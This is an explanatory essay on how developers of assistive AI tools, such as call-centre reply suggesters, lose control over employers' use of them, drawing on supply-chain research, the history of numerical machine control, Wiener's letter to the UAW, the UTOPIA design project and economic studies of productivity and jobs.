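# How AI developers lose control over employers' use of assistive tools

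## What does it mean for developers to lose control of a tool built to assist?

Software companies sell many AI tools as assistants that draft a letter, flag something odd on a scan or propose an answer, and leave a person to do the job. The developer of such a tool seldom runs the workplace where people use it. Once an employer buys or licenses the tool, the employer decides whether to use it to advise staff, monitor them, direct them or take over their work. Here, developers "lose control" when that decision passes to the organisations that deploy their tools. AI systems that escape human control altogether are a separate subject.

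In an invented example, a developer sells a call-centre assistant to four employers. While a customer types or speaks, the software searches the company's help articles and shows the human agent a suggested reply, which the agent can send, edit or replace. The engineers designed it for new recruits, who do not yet know the refund rules by heart.

The first tells its agents that using the suggestions is optional. This is assistive use, in which the worker keeps the task and the real power to decide, while the tool informs, drafts or advises. Vendors describe real products this way. FernandoCastro, an employee of the software company ServiceNow, writes in a guide to its chat-reply feature that agents can edit, ignore or replace its suggestions.

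The second employer leaves every button where it was and adds a monthly score for the share of replies that follow the suggestion. Agents can still ignore the software, but anyone who scores below 80 per cent has a talk with a supervisor. The product often comes with the data needed for such a score. The ServiceNow guide lists the percentage of replies using suggested content as a key metric, though it presents this as a sign of consistent tone and doesn't mention discipline. *By Playbook Adherence Metrics*, a manual page from another vendor, Kore.ai, explains how an employer sets a minimum percentage for following a prescribed procedure and includes assessing individual agents among the uses.

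The third employer runs the tool exactly as the first does, and its agents get faster. If 100 agents each resolve 25 per cent more queries an hour and customers send no more queries than before, 80 agents can do the work, and the employer lets 20 go. If queries also rose by a quarter, all 100 would stay busy. The number of staff needed changes by a factor of (1 + *v*)/(1 + *g*), where *v* is the growth in queries and *g* the growth in output per agent. The software affects *g*, but it doesn't determine *v* or whether the employer would rather use the saved time for longer conversations.

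The fourth employer lets the software send replies with no agent involved. This is replacement, meaning that the tool takes over a task or decision that a worker used to handle. The change can be as small as ticking a box. Pega's *Suggested replies configuration* describes an earlier version of the company's customer-service product, in which an administrator ticks a box marked "Allow auto-response". The software then sends a reply whenever its confidence score passes a set threshold, and the agent can't edit or cancel it. Cisco's contact-centre software offers the same choice for actions such as opening a case or booking an appointment. According to Webex's *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions*, the employer's administrator picks either a "moderated" mode, in which the agent must approve each action, or an "unmoderated" one, in which the agent is notified when the software acts. Moderated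 mode is a form of human review, which requires a person to check an AI output before it takes effect.

The difference between the first two employers, at least, also exists among real ones. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* describes customer service agents in India who worked with software of this kind. Some had clear guidance to treat its prompts as suggestions. Agents at other companies had to follow the prompts closely, except perhaps in extreme circumstances, and some employers used the software's assessments directly in performance evaluations.

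### Who decides what

Several parties stand between the engineer who designs a call-centre assistant's suggestion box and the agent who looks at it, and each makes its own decisions about the assistant.

| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Engineers | How the model drafts a reply, what the agent's screen shows, how easily the agent can change the text |
| Developer's management | Whether to offer an automatic mode or an adherence report, whom to sell to, which uses the contract forbids |
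| Reseller or software integrator | Which model to connect to the customer's records and phone system, and often the initial settings |
| Employer | Whether to buy, for what purpose, which modes to switch on, how many agents to keep |
| Manager | Whether a suggestion counts as advice or instruction on this team, and what happens to people who ignore it |
| Worker | Whether to send, edit or discard the reply at hand, so far as the settings and the manager leave room |

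The word "developer" covers the parties in the top two rows, who can want different things. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. One, a technical lead at a firm with defence customers, described program managers as a buffer between the engineers and the users, and was glad of it. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but regretted having had no part in it. Engineers can therefore lose control of a tool within their own company, before any customer uses it. Where engineers did have influence, it could be informal. One team that disliked a request to track garment workers' movements kept postponing the project until the client went away.

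Developers formally manage how their models are used through a usage policy, a contractual list of forbidden uses and required safeguards. The policy binds whoever signs it, which may not be the employer. A cloud company may resell the model, and an integrator (a firm that fits software into a customer's existing systems) may build the product around it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that typically no single actor controls the whole chain, and that actors may understand little about others even one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places this horizon roughly where an actor's own contracts end. In the call-centre case, the company that trained the model knows the software firm that pays for access, but may not know about the call centre or the supervisor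 who chose 80 per cent.

The developer still has some power. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a customer usually depends on a large AI provider far more than the provider depends on any one customer, and that the provider can rewrite its terms or withdraw a service. A large developer may therefore have a lot of control over whether an employer can use the model but very little over how a supervisor uses it on a given shift.

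Developers can lose control of a tool without any one party deciding to change how it is used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says of risk in general that it can arise from how several parties' technologies interact, rather than from one party's isolated decision, and that it may not show until the system is in use. In a hypothetical call centre, the vendor adds an adoption report because customers like dashboards, and the integrator leaves it on. The employer sets a target for call length for unrelated reasons, and a supervisor starts reading the adoption rankings aloud on Mondays. None of them chose to turn the tool's suggestions into orders, but a sensible call agent will treat them as orders.

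Still, employers have the most influence over how a tool is used, and much of it comes from choices they make before buying one. Partnership on AI traces the effects of workplace AI to business choices, such as how much discretion staff have and whether the company wants them to stay. A company that gives its workers autonomy will tend to value non-binding advice, while one that relies on short tenures and little training will see more use in software that checks each step.

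### What the developer can see, change and withdraw after the sale

How much control a developer keeps depends largely on how the tool reaches the employer, usually as a finished product, an API or an open-weight model.

The developer of a finished product supplies everything, including the screen the worker looks at, and commonly runs the product on servers it controls. Its engineers choose which settings an employer can access, and they can change the product for all customers at once. For example, Microsoft stopped supporting case and knowledge suggestions in its customer-service software from 2 June 2025 (*Manage smart assist*). That October, it announced that it had switched off another suggestion feature by default after reports that the feature was using more tokens (the units of text by which vendors meter AI use) than intended (*Intent-based suggestions has been disabled*, 2025).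 Customers could switch it back on.

A vendor can use this power to loosen a limit as easily as to tighten one. In an earlier version of its guide for agents, Zendesk told them "you're always in control" and said that the software would not send a response or take an action until they accepted the suggestion. The current guide, *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, adds an exception. An employer's administrator may approve certain actions in advance, and the software then performs them without asking the agent. Most of these actions only look something up, such as the shipping status of an order, and refunds still generally need an agent's approval. The change is modest, but Zendesk made it itself, and it gave every employer with the product an option that the earlier guide had ruled out.

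Finished products also produce the fullest records of how people work with them. But the developer may not be allowed to read those records, because business customers expect confidentiality from their vendors, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) observes.

An API is a programming interface that lets a company's software call a model directly, without the developer's own chat or work product. The customer's software sends the conversation to the developer's server, receives the model's reply, and does whatever its programmers specified. The developer can update the model, retire it or refuse service, but the customer designs the interface and decides whether a person must approve each reply. The developer also cannot easily tell whether the model is assisting human agents or replacing them. A request for a draft looks the same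 whether an agent will read the draft or the software will forward it at once, unless the customer specifies which in its instructions to the model.

Developers can still see some API traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These may contain prompts and responses, though customers with OpenAI's approval can have their content excluded. Such logs can show that someone requested something forbidden, but not that a call centre let 20 people go.

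A developer loses even that view when customers use its model through a reseller. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service named Bedrock, and AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS does not share customers' prompts or outputs with the firms that made the models. Some of those firms require human review as a condition of access, so for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and may review it itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS may ask a customer about its use and suspend access if the customer breaks the applicable terms or does not answer.

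Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so an employer can run the model on its own or rented machines, without the developer's servers. While a developer hosts a model, it can monitor usage, limit it, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access or discontinue the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). It can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The employer can retrain that copy for another purpose or build it into an automated system without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. The developer can publish a better version, but the employer doesn't have to install it. The developer can also attach a licence, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that licence terms give little practical protection once the weights are public. The developer's control therefore lies mostly in what it decides before release, including whether to open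 access in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns the monitoring of use after release to the platforms that distribute the model and the organisations that deploy it.

The vendor of the call-centre assistant may combine these forms by selling a finished product that calls someone else's model through an API, or that runs an open-weight model on the vendor's servers. The product then has two developers. The vendor has some control over the settings, while the model's developer has some control over the model only when the product uses the API. Either may assume that the other is watching how the assistant is used.

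### Deciding, monitoring and employing

People arguing over whether a tool assists or harms workers may mean any of three outcomes, which can change independently: who makes decisions within a task, how closely the employer monitors the people doing it, and how many people the employer keeps.

Whether a use is assistive depends only on who decides within a task. An approve button doesn't ensure that the worker decides. If a support agent has four seconds per reply, no access to the customer's file, or a supervisor who frowns on edits, the review is only a formality, usually called rubber-stamping.

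Employers can monitor workers more closely even when workers remain free to decide. Webex's *Test and monitor Real-Time Assist performance* describes a record of every interaction in which the assistant made suggestions. The record includes the transcript, each suggestion, any changes the agent made to an action before submitting it, and the agent's name. Webex offers it for auditing and debugging, but an employer could also use it to see who disagrees with the software and how often. This complicates reliance on human review, because the step that leaves the agent in charge also records each decision the agent makes. Other products combine advice and surveillance in a single function. In Microsoft's contact-centre software, an administrator can have the system detect a violation during a conversation, show the representative a "nudge" and suggest what to write next.

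Whether a tool assists workers does not determine how many jobs remain, as the third employer's arithmetic showed. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define labor-augmenting technologies as those that make workers more effective at tasks they already do, and automating technologies as those that substitute machines or algorithms for tasks workers used to perform. They write that even labor-augmenting technologies do not guarantee higher demand for labor or higher earnings. When each worker produces more, prices may fall, and whether workers gain depends on how far prices fall. A tool can therefore assist workers in every conversation while the call centre employs fewer and fewer of them.

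A tool can also take over a worker's decisions without eliminating the job. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an aircraft-maintenance system that uses a helmet camera to direct a technician through each inspection. Airlines would still need technicians, and might even hire more, but the technicians would supply little beyond eyes and hands. The researchers expect their pay to fall as a result. But replacing part of a worker's job doesn't always harm the worker. The Indian call-centre agents who spoke to Partnership on AI were pleased that software had taken over the typing of caller details, which had strained their eyes and wrists.

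A developer who wants a tool to help people may care about all of this, but would need different means for each part. An engineer can make a suggestion easy to reject, but it is much harder to see what design feature would stop an employer from hiring fewer people next year. How does control over a tool pass from its developers to those who deploy it, even when the developers meant it to assist? And what in the tool's design, the developer's contracts, agreements with workers or the law could keep it in assistive use after the sale?

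## Did earlier toolmakers keep a say over how their machines were used?

Long before anyone sold AI as an assistant, engineers disagreed about whether machines should rely on skilled workers or do without them. In the American machine-tool industry, this disagreement took place in the late 1940s, during a bitter fight between large companies and their unions. Some engineers designed an automatic machine that still needed a skilled worker to program it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to help industry automate and took his ideas to a union instead. In the 1980s, Scandinavian researchers designed newspaper tools with the people who would use them.

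### A recording or a list of numbers

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or milling machine, that cuts metal into parts. On a conventional one, a machinist reads the blueprint and decides how fast to run the machine, how deep to cut and when to stop and measure. After the Second World War, several inventors tried to run these machines automatically from a tape, but they disagreed about what the tape should contain.

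In record-playback, the tape that controlled a machine tool contained a recording of a machinist's movements. *Forces of Production*, a history by Noble (2011, first published in 1984), describes the system that Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee built at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York. A machinist made the first part by hand or guided a stylus around a template of it. Devices on the machine turned its movement along each axis into electrical signals, which a recorder stored on separate channels of a magnetic tape. During playback, the signals drove motors that repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The shop needed a new recording to produce a different part.

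Numerical control did away with the recording. A programmer worked from the blueprint, imagined every cut in order and wrote detailed numerical instructions, which the machine followed from a punched tape. Someone still had to try the tape on the machine and correct the programmer's mistakes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed this system for the Air Force. Its version ran on about 15,000 commands a minute, so preparing a tape required a computer. Noble likens record-playback to the player pianos that captured a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards someone prepared from a drawing of the cloth.

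Under both record-playback and numerical control, a machine with a finished tape was supposed to need only an unskilled operator to load and unload it. A machinist made the tape on the shop floor under record-playback, while a programmer made it in an office under numerical control.

Record-playback was hardly the workers' own machine, though. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, described it as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let a firm hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work. GE's engineers themselves did the machining for the demonstrations and didn't tell the union about the project. The machine would have kept a few machinists in a central role, but many of their colleagues might have lost theirs.

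### Why GE dropped record-playback

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control largely because it gave them control over the shop floor. After GE lost a long strike in 1946, its vice president Lemuel Boulware reportedly told managers that employees had come to believe they were in charge, and that management had to reverse this. Customers had similar worries. Bethlehem Steel asked GE for an automatic grinding machine, complaining that operators were deciding how many steel rolls to finish in a day. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, the number of cuts and output, and he saw no reason why management shouldn't have that control. Many visitors to the demonstrations wanted to turn drawings directly into instructions, without copying a machinist.

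Much of this testimony comes from engineers' recollections decades later, and Noble's own book contains plenty of evidence for a more ordinary explanation, that record-playback had technical and commercial problems. It reproduced any error in the template, and its motors could add more during both recording and playback. The early version couldn't play a tape faster than the machinist had recorded it. It used some 200 electronic tubes, which manufacturing managers thought too complex for a shop floor. It could also do only what a machinist could already do, while the Air Force was beginning to want machines that cut along five axes at once. GE sold its controls only to machine tool builders, who disliked innovations that made their existing designs obsolete. Palmer thought that machine shops would have wanted record-playback but never heard of it.

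Noble answers that GE never paid for the work that might have fixed these faults, and that machinists' abilities were enough for more than 90 per cent of metalworking. The evidence on cost favours him. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 that recording was likely to be much cheaper because it needed no high-speed computer, and recommended that he himself put all his energy into developing it. At a meeting that summer, Edwards and engineers from GE and a machine-tool builder agreed that numerical control wasn't ready for production. The journalist James Fallows, who found parts of Noble's book overstated, accepted that the first numerically controlled machines were so expensive that companies used them only when the Air Force subsidised them.

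So numerical control did not win by being cheaper. But the Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts at almost any price, and that could explain the outcome even if nobody wanted to weaken machinists. Managers' wish for control, the Air Force's requirements and MIT's enthusiasm for computers all favoured the same machine, and it is hard to tell from this history which was decisive. Air Force records might have helped, but the most important ones no longer existed when Noble began his research.

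The engineers who favoured record-playback lost their say before factories had adopted the machine. GE moved Holmes and Peaslee to other projects, and Holmes suspected that the company wanted to stop him from spending more money. GE sold one full record-playback system, which soon ran on computer-made tapes instead. Owning the invention didn't help much either. Albert Thomas, an independent inventor, held 19 patents on a simpler control system and the devices that made its tapes. He could use them to stop others from copying the design, but not to get a customer with the Air Force's budget. He licensed the system to two small companies, and neither managed to sell it.

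### Who programmed the machines that factories bought

Some early evidence suggests that a machine's design strongly affected whether machinists kept control of programming after numerical control prevailed. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied the automatic machines in use there. As Noble reports, Christenson found that machinists kept control of the process only where a shop used record-playback or another form of manual programming. Machinists in those shops also kept the same pay scale. He doubted that this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions from the shop floor to the planning department.

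B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, disagreed with Noble in a letter published in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. Kuttner pointed to job shops, small firms that make parts to order, where numerical control suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen a shop adopt it successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge. The machinist both planned and supervised the cuts, which Kuttner called the opposite of deskilling. He conceded that aerospace firms had separated the two jobs, but thought they owned fewer than 10 per cent of the machines.

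Kuttner had a business interest in the subject, and his figures look doubtful. Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment. Still, Kuttner's point holds even if his experience wasn't typical, because a few shops where machinists program are enough to show that the machine alone doesn't rule it out. Kelley (1990), in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, asked how workplaces that let blue-collar workers program differed from others.

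This is consistent with Noble's account of why GE abandoned record-playback, but it makes it harder to infer the machinist's job from the machine's design. Numerical control made it easy for employers to move programming into an office, yet some left it with the machinist. Who does the programming also doesn't determine how many people a factory employs. According to *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022), computerised machine tools have been replacing semi-skilled manufacturing workers since the 1970s.

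### Wiener's refusal and his letter to a union

Wiener taught mathematics at MIT and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. After the war, a Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply in January 1947.

In the reply, reprinted in a later edition of his *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener acknowledged that the government owned the paper and that the engineer could get it with enough effort, so withholding it was only a symbolic protest. But he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

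In 1949 GE twice asked Wiener to advise or lecture its engineers on automatic control, and he declined both times. One request came from the Schenectady department that had developed record-playback. That August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). The letter, published online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), describes a cheap, fast computer that would read instruments and control machinery. Wiener expected such computers to lead to factories without employees. He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, but that a war could bring large-scale unemployment within two.

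Wiener wrote that turning GE down wasn't enough, because the method was obvious and someone else would soon suggest it. He proposed that Reuther's union get ahead of the corporations by helping to produce the machines, with the profits going to an organisation that served labour. If Reuther thought it wiser to suppress the ideas completely, Wiener would support that instead. He asked for no payment and offered to share his technical knowledge. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would look for a company with a decent labour policy, though he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the ideas.

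Judging by a passage from his book *Cybernetics* (1948), since republished as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener thought inventors had very little control over how their inventions were used. He argued that an inventor who suppressed a technology would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. The best that he and others like him could do was to help the public understand the technology and keep their own work in fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. A year later he was willing to back suppression if the UAW wanted it, presumably because a large union might manage what a lone inventor could not. He had already approached officials of the CIO, the federation to which the UAW belonged. They were sympathetic, but neither he nor they could make further progress.

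Reuther did take an interest. The Walter P. Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists copies of their correspondence from 1949 to 1952. According to Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006), the two men considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but nothing came of it. By 1955 automation was on the agenda of the UAW's bargaining conference, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1955) carried the report. Reuther also demanded a guaranteed annual wage. In an article from the time, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, he presents it as a way to support displaced workers while they retrained and relocated. The wage would have helped workers after automation displaced them, whereas Wiener had invited the union to help build the machines.

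Industry adopted automatic control despite Wiener's refusal, and others at his own university went on to build numerical control. He withheld only his own labour, some of which he put into artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. His refusal also got him an audience. According to TIME's *Come the Revolution*, he was guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where he warned that automatic factories might arrive too quickly. In the 1954 edition of his book, Wiener wrote that two large meetings with business representatives had left him less pessimistic.

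Wiener's unemployment forecast was wrong, at least about the timing. In 1969, twenty years after his letter, US unemployment averaged about 3.5 per cent. An inventor who withholds work because of how employers will use it has to predict that use, and Wiener was no better at this than many economists.

### UTOPIA and design with the workers

In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership he called man-computer symbiosis, in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. Vendors now sell something close to this as assistance. But Licklider was interested in how a person and a computer could think together, and he did not discuss whether an employer would keep to that division of labour.

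Scandinavian unions and researchers took up the part of the problem that concerned employers. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, traces their work to 1970, when computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers, sponsored by state and union programmes, began studying the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories. The best-known project to follow was UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1985, as newspapers were bringing computers into production. About fifteen people took part, and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union appointed representatives from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to follow the work. According to Bauhaus Dessau, one of the project's central questions was whether knowing more about new technologies could give unions more influence over working conditions.

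The UTOPIA group worked on computer tools for handling images and graphics. It involved graphic workers from the start through low-tech prototyping, in which a worker does a familiar task with a rough mock-up of the equipment, rather than reading a specification, and notices what is missing or awkward. The group can then change the mock-up before anyone has paid for software. One of UTOPIA's mock-ups stood in for a printer. The project also had a possible route into a real product because it cooperated with the newspaper *Aftonbladet* and with Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier that was developing a text and image system.

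Bødker and Ehn, two of the participants, later wrote in *Co-operative Design* that the project aimed to give users a voice and so produce better systems. They stress the influence of its method, a result they call "secondary" but credit with a great impact on IT design in general. A method like this would spread easily because any software firm can build a mock-up and invite a few users to try it without committing anyone to anything about staffing or monitoring.

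UTOPIA's political setting was much harder to copy. A union spanning four countries took part, the supplier belonged to the state, and *Aftonbladet* was a Social Democratic newspaper. In *NowHere*, Ehn adds that this kind of design developed alongside major reforms of Scandinavian labour law on the work environment and co-determination, which gives employees a say in company decisions. He quotes a hopeful 1985 editorial from an American magazine: "Today Scandinavia, tomorrow, perhaps, the rest of the world". A company elsewhere could adopt the design sessions without the unions or the laws. Its workers would then have a say in the screen's design, but not necessarily in how their employer used the system.

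Workers who get a say only after the sale may not be able to change much, even on the screen. Myers studied machinists whose employer had bought MachineTech, a product that logs, among other things, why machines stand idle. The machinists complained to managers, who passed the complaints to the vendor's customer support team. The vendor responded by changing settings such as the downtime categories. The machinists' objections to surveillance and questions about access to the data brought no changes, because addressing them would have required the vendor to reprogram the product.

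## Does the tool or the employer decide whether AI assists or replaces?

Numerical control didn't determine whether machinists or office staff would program machine tools. Economists disagree about how much an AI tool's design determines its effect on workers. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson think developers can build tools that make workers' skills more valuable, but that they build too few. Joshua Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb doubt that anyone can reliably identify such tools in advance. If they are right, a developer who sets out to assist workers may have little idea which workers the product will help.

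### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They define expertise as the know-how required for a particular task, such as welding or translating. Workers earn good pay for their expertise only if someone needs the task done and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but a guard can learn the job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000.

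The economists then sort technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from electricians' work.

| Kind | What it does | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down, depending on prices |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes a machine better, cheaper or faster at its current task | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices |
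| Automating | Hands workers' tasks to a machine or algorithm | A robot that installs cable | Down |
| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do what once took someone else's expertise | A pulse oximeter, which lets a technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, often down for the people who did the task before |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up |

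All five raise productivity, but the economists call only the last unambiguously pro-worker. A cable stripper lets an electrician wire more rooms in a day, but it may also push down the price of wiring. A cable-installing robot does electricians' work no matter how much demand for cabling grows. Ethernet gave electricians something new to plan and install, so they gained work without taking it from anyone. Such gains add up over time, and in 2018 more than six in ten American workers had a specialty that didn't exist in 1940.

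New jobs don't automatically count as new work. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but they were quick to learn and paid little. Acemoglu and colleagues see this as closer to more work than to new work.

They don't regard the other four kinds as bad. Automation can make things cheaper for everyone, and most real products combine several kinds. But their standard is demanding, and assistive tools don't always meet it. A tool that drafts replies for an agent to accept or reject can be fully assistive and still lower agents' pay, because it makes their skill easier to find.

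### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The helmet-camera system described earlier, which would lower aircraft technicians' pay, is one of three imaginary products in the same paper. It is called the Automator, and its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" could use it to maintain a plane.

The second product, the Assistant, still requires a technician with training and experience. The technician uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the software asks further questions, recommends tests and repairs, and completes the paperwork. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. Technicians can then handle rare faults they couldn't before, and juniors become experts sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this much closer to pro-worker AI, though experienced technicians may face more competition from novices. They fully approve of only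 the third product, Liftoff, which trains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, a job that almost nobody does yet. Even Liftoff's graduates might one day resent a successor product that trained their competitors.

The Automator is designed to give instructions, while the Assistant relies on its user's knowledge, but an airline could narrow this gap. It could order its technicians to follow the Assistant's recommendations exactly, and later hire people who can do little else. Or it could give the Automator to experienced technicians as a checklist. In the United States, uncertified technicians must work under a certified mechanic, which would limit how much an airline could rely on cheaper staff. A licensing rule unrelated to the software therefore partly protects technicians' pay in this example.

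The paper also discusses the AI search tools that American patent examiners have been able to use since 2021. One of them, More Like This, finds documents similar to those an examiner already considers relevant. If examiners use the time they save to make deeper comparisons than they could before, Acemoglu and colleagues would almost surely count the tool as pro-worker. If examiners only do their existing tasks faster, it may just save labour. An office that raised quotas in response to the tool would push its examiners towards the second outcome, even though the software is the same.

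### The same software for cleaners and drivers

Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps, which is the closest they come to answering whether the tool or the employer decides. A start-up developed the first, Empowerment Companion, with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It is an AI assistant for low-paid workers, and cleaners use it. It analyses their work orders, prompts each worker through the tasks and can recommend a product for a stubborn grease stain, with a video on how to use it. It then uses computer vision to check whether the job meets the contract, and sends the worker back if any work remains. The second, Amazon Flex, is the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers.

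The economists guess that the two apps use similar technology. They say the apps differ in intent. Empowerment Companion is meant to support workers' autonomy, while Amazon apparently designed Flex for central monitoring and control. They call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker.

This is only a guess about the software. The apps differ in at least one way, since nothing in the description of Empowerment Companion suggests that it can dismiss anyone. But it already checks each worker's jobs, and an employer could base dismissals on those checks without changing the software.

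A bigger problem is that "intention" could mean the developer's or the employer's, and these two examples can't show which one matters. Amazon runs Flex for its own deliveries, and the start-up worked with an organisation that employs the kind of people it wanted to help, so in both cases the developer and the employer presumably wanted much the same thing. A harder case would be one where the start-up sold its app to a cleaning contractor that used the checks to rank its staff and set a faster pace. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether employers will find Empowerment Companion more profitable when they use it like Flex, and say that they can't answer with confidence.

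### An early assistant in one company's call centres

The best-known evidence on AI assistance at work comes from the kind of call-centre software described earlier. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The assistant used an early version of OpenAI's GPT models, which its vendor had trained further on the company's chats, marking which ones came from the best agents. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore or edit its suggestions. The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, but the company introduced the software mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

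The company couldn't train everyone at once, so agents in the same team got the assistant at different times. This let the researchers compare the change in each agent's work after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it. Agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more chats an hour, a gain of about 15 per cent from a starting average of 1.97.

Agents in their first month gained most, resolving about 0.7 more chats an hour, while those with over a year's experience showed no gain. After two months with the assistant, agents did as well as those who had worked for more than six months without it. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth resolved no more chats than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

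Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but gains were similar among 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot. There were also signs that agents learned from the software. When it broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its advice closely. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, this is mostly expertise-leveling. The software spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, and the best agents gained the least.

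*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that supports the same conclusion. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba, working with the researchers, randomly gave some of its chat agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Agents with access worked faster and got better ratings on average, though customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents handled several chats at once, and using the assistant kept them away from each chat for longer, which may explain the decline.

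Neither study can separate the tool's effect from the employer's choices, because both companies let agents reject the advice. Agents at the American company followed only 38 per cent of it on average. A supervisor who demanded 80 per cent might get different results, possibly worse ones from the best agents. Alibaba had also automated part of the work. Its customers reached a human agent only if a chatbot failed first, so the company used AI to replace agents at the first step and to assist them at the second.

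### From a 15 per cent gain to a number of jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the company's total hiring or pay, but they roughly estimate that the company could handle the same number of customer problems with 12 per cent fewer hours of work. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure and also shows what would have to happen for the jobs to survive.

Suppose 100 agents handle 100 contacts each in a week, and the tool raises this to 115 each. If the total number of contacts stays the same, about 87 agents can do the work.

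But cheaper support may attract more contacts. With wages fixed, the labour cost of each contact falls to 1/1.15 of what it was, or by 13 per cent. Suppose the price falls by the same proportion. How many more contacts arrive depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* is constant, contacts rise by a factor of 1.15^*e*. Dividing by the higher output per agent gives employment of

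100 × 1.15^(*e* − 1).

This is about 93 agents when *e* is 0.5, 100 when it is 1, and 107 when it is 1.5. So the same tool, with the same effect on every agent, can destroy or create jobs. The second row of the table below repeats the calculation for an employer that passes on only half the saving, so the price falls by 6.5 per cent.

| Share of the saving passed on | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
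|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 93 | 100 | 107 |
| Half | 87 | 90 | 93 | 96 |

If the employer passes half the saving on to customers, *e* would have to be about 2.1 for it to keep all 100 agents. Competition may force an employer to cut prices, but otherwise the employer decides. A company that supports its own products may not charge for calls at all, in which case the main burden on its customers is the wait. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that some people may now avoid calling because of long waits. More of them may call if the employer uses the extra capacity to shorten the queue, but not if it cuts staff until the queue is as long as before.

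The employer also chooses whether wages stay fixed, as assumed here. If it raised pay by 15 per cent to match output, neither the labour cost per contact nor the price would fall, and it would need 87 better-paid agents. Managers at the American company thought that agents may have earned larger bonuses with the assistant, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them.

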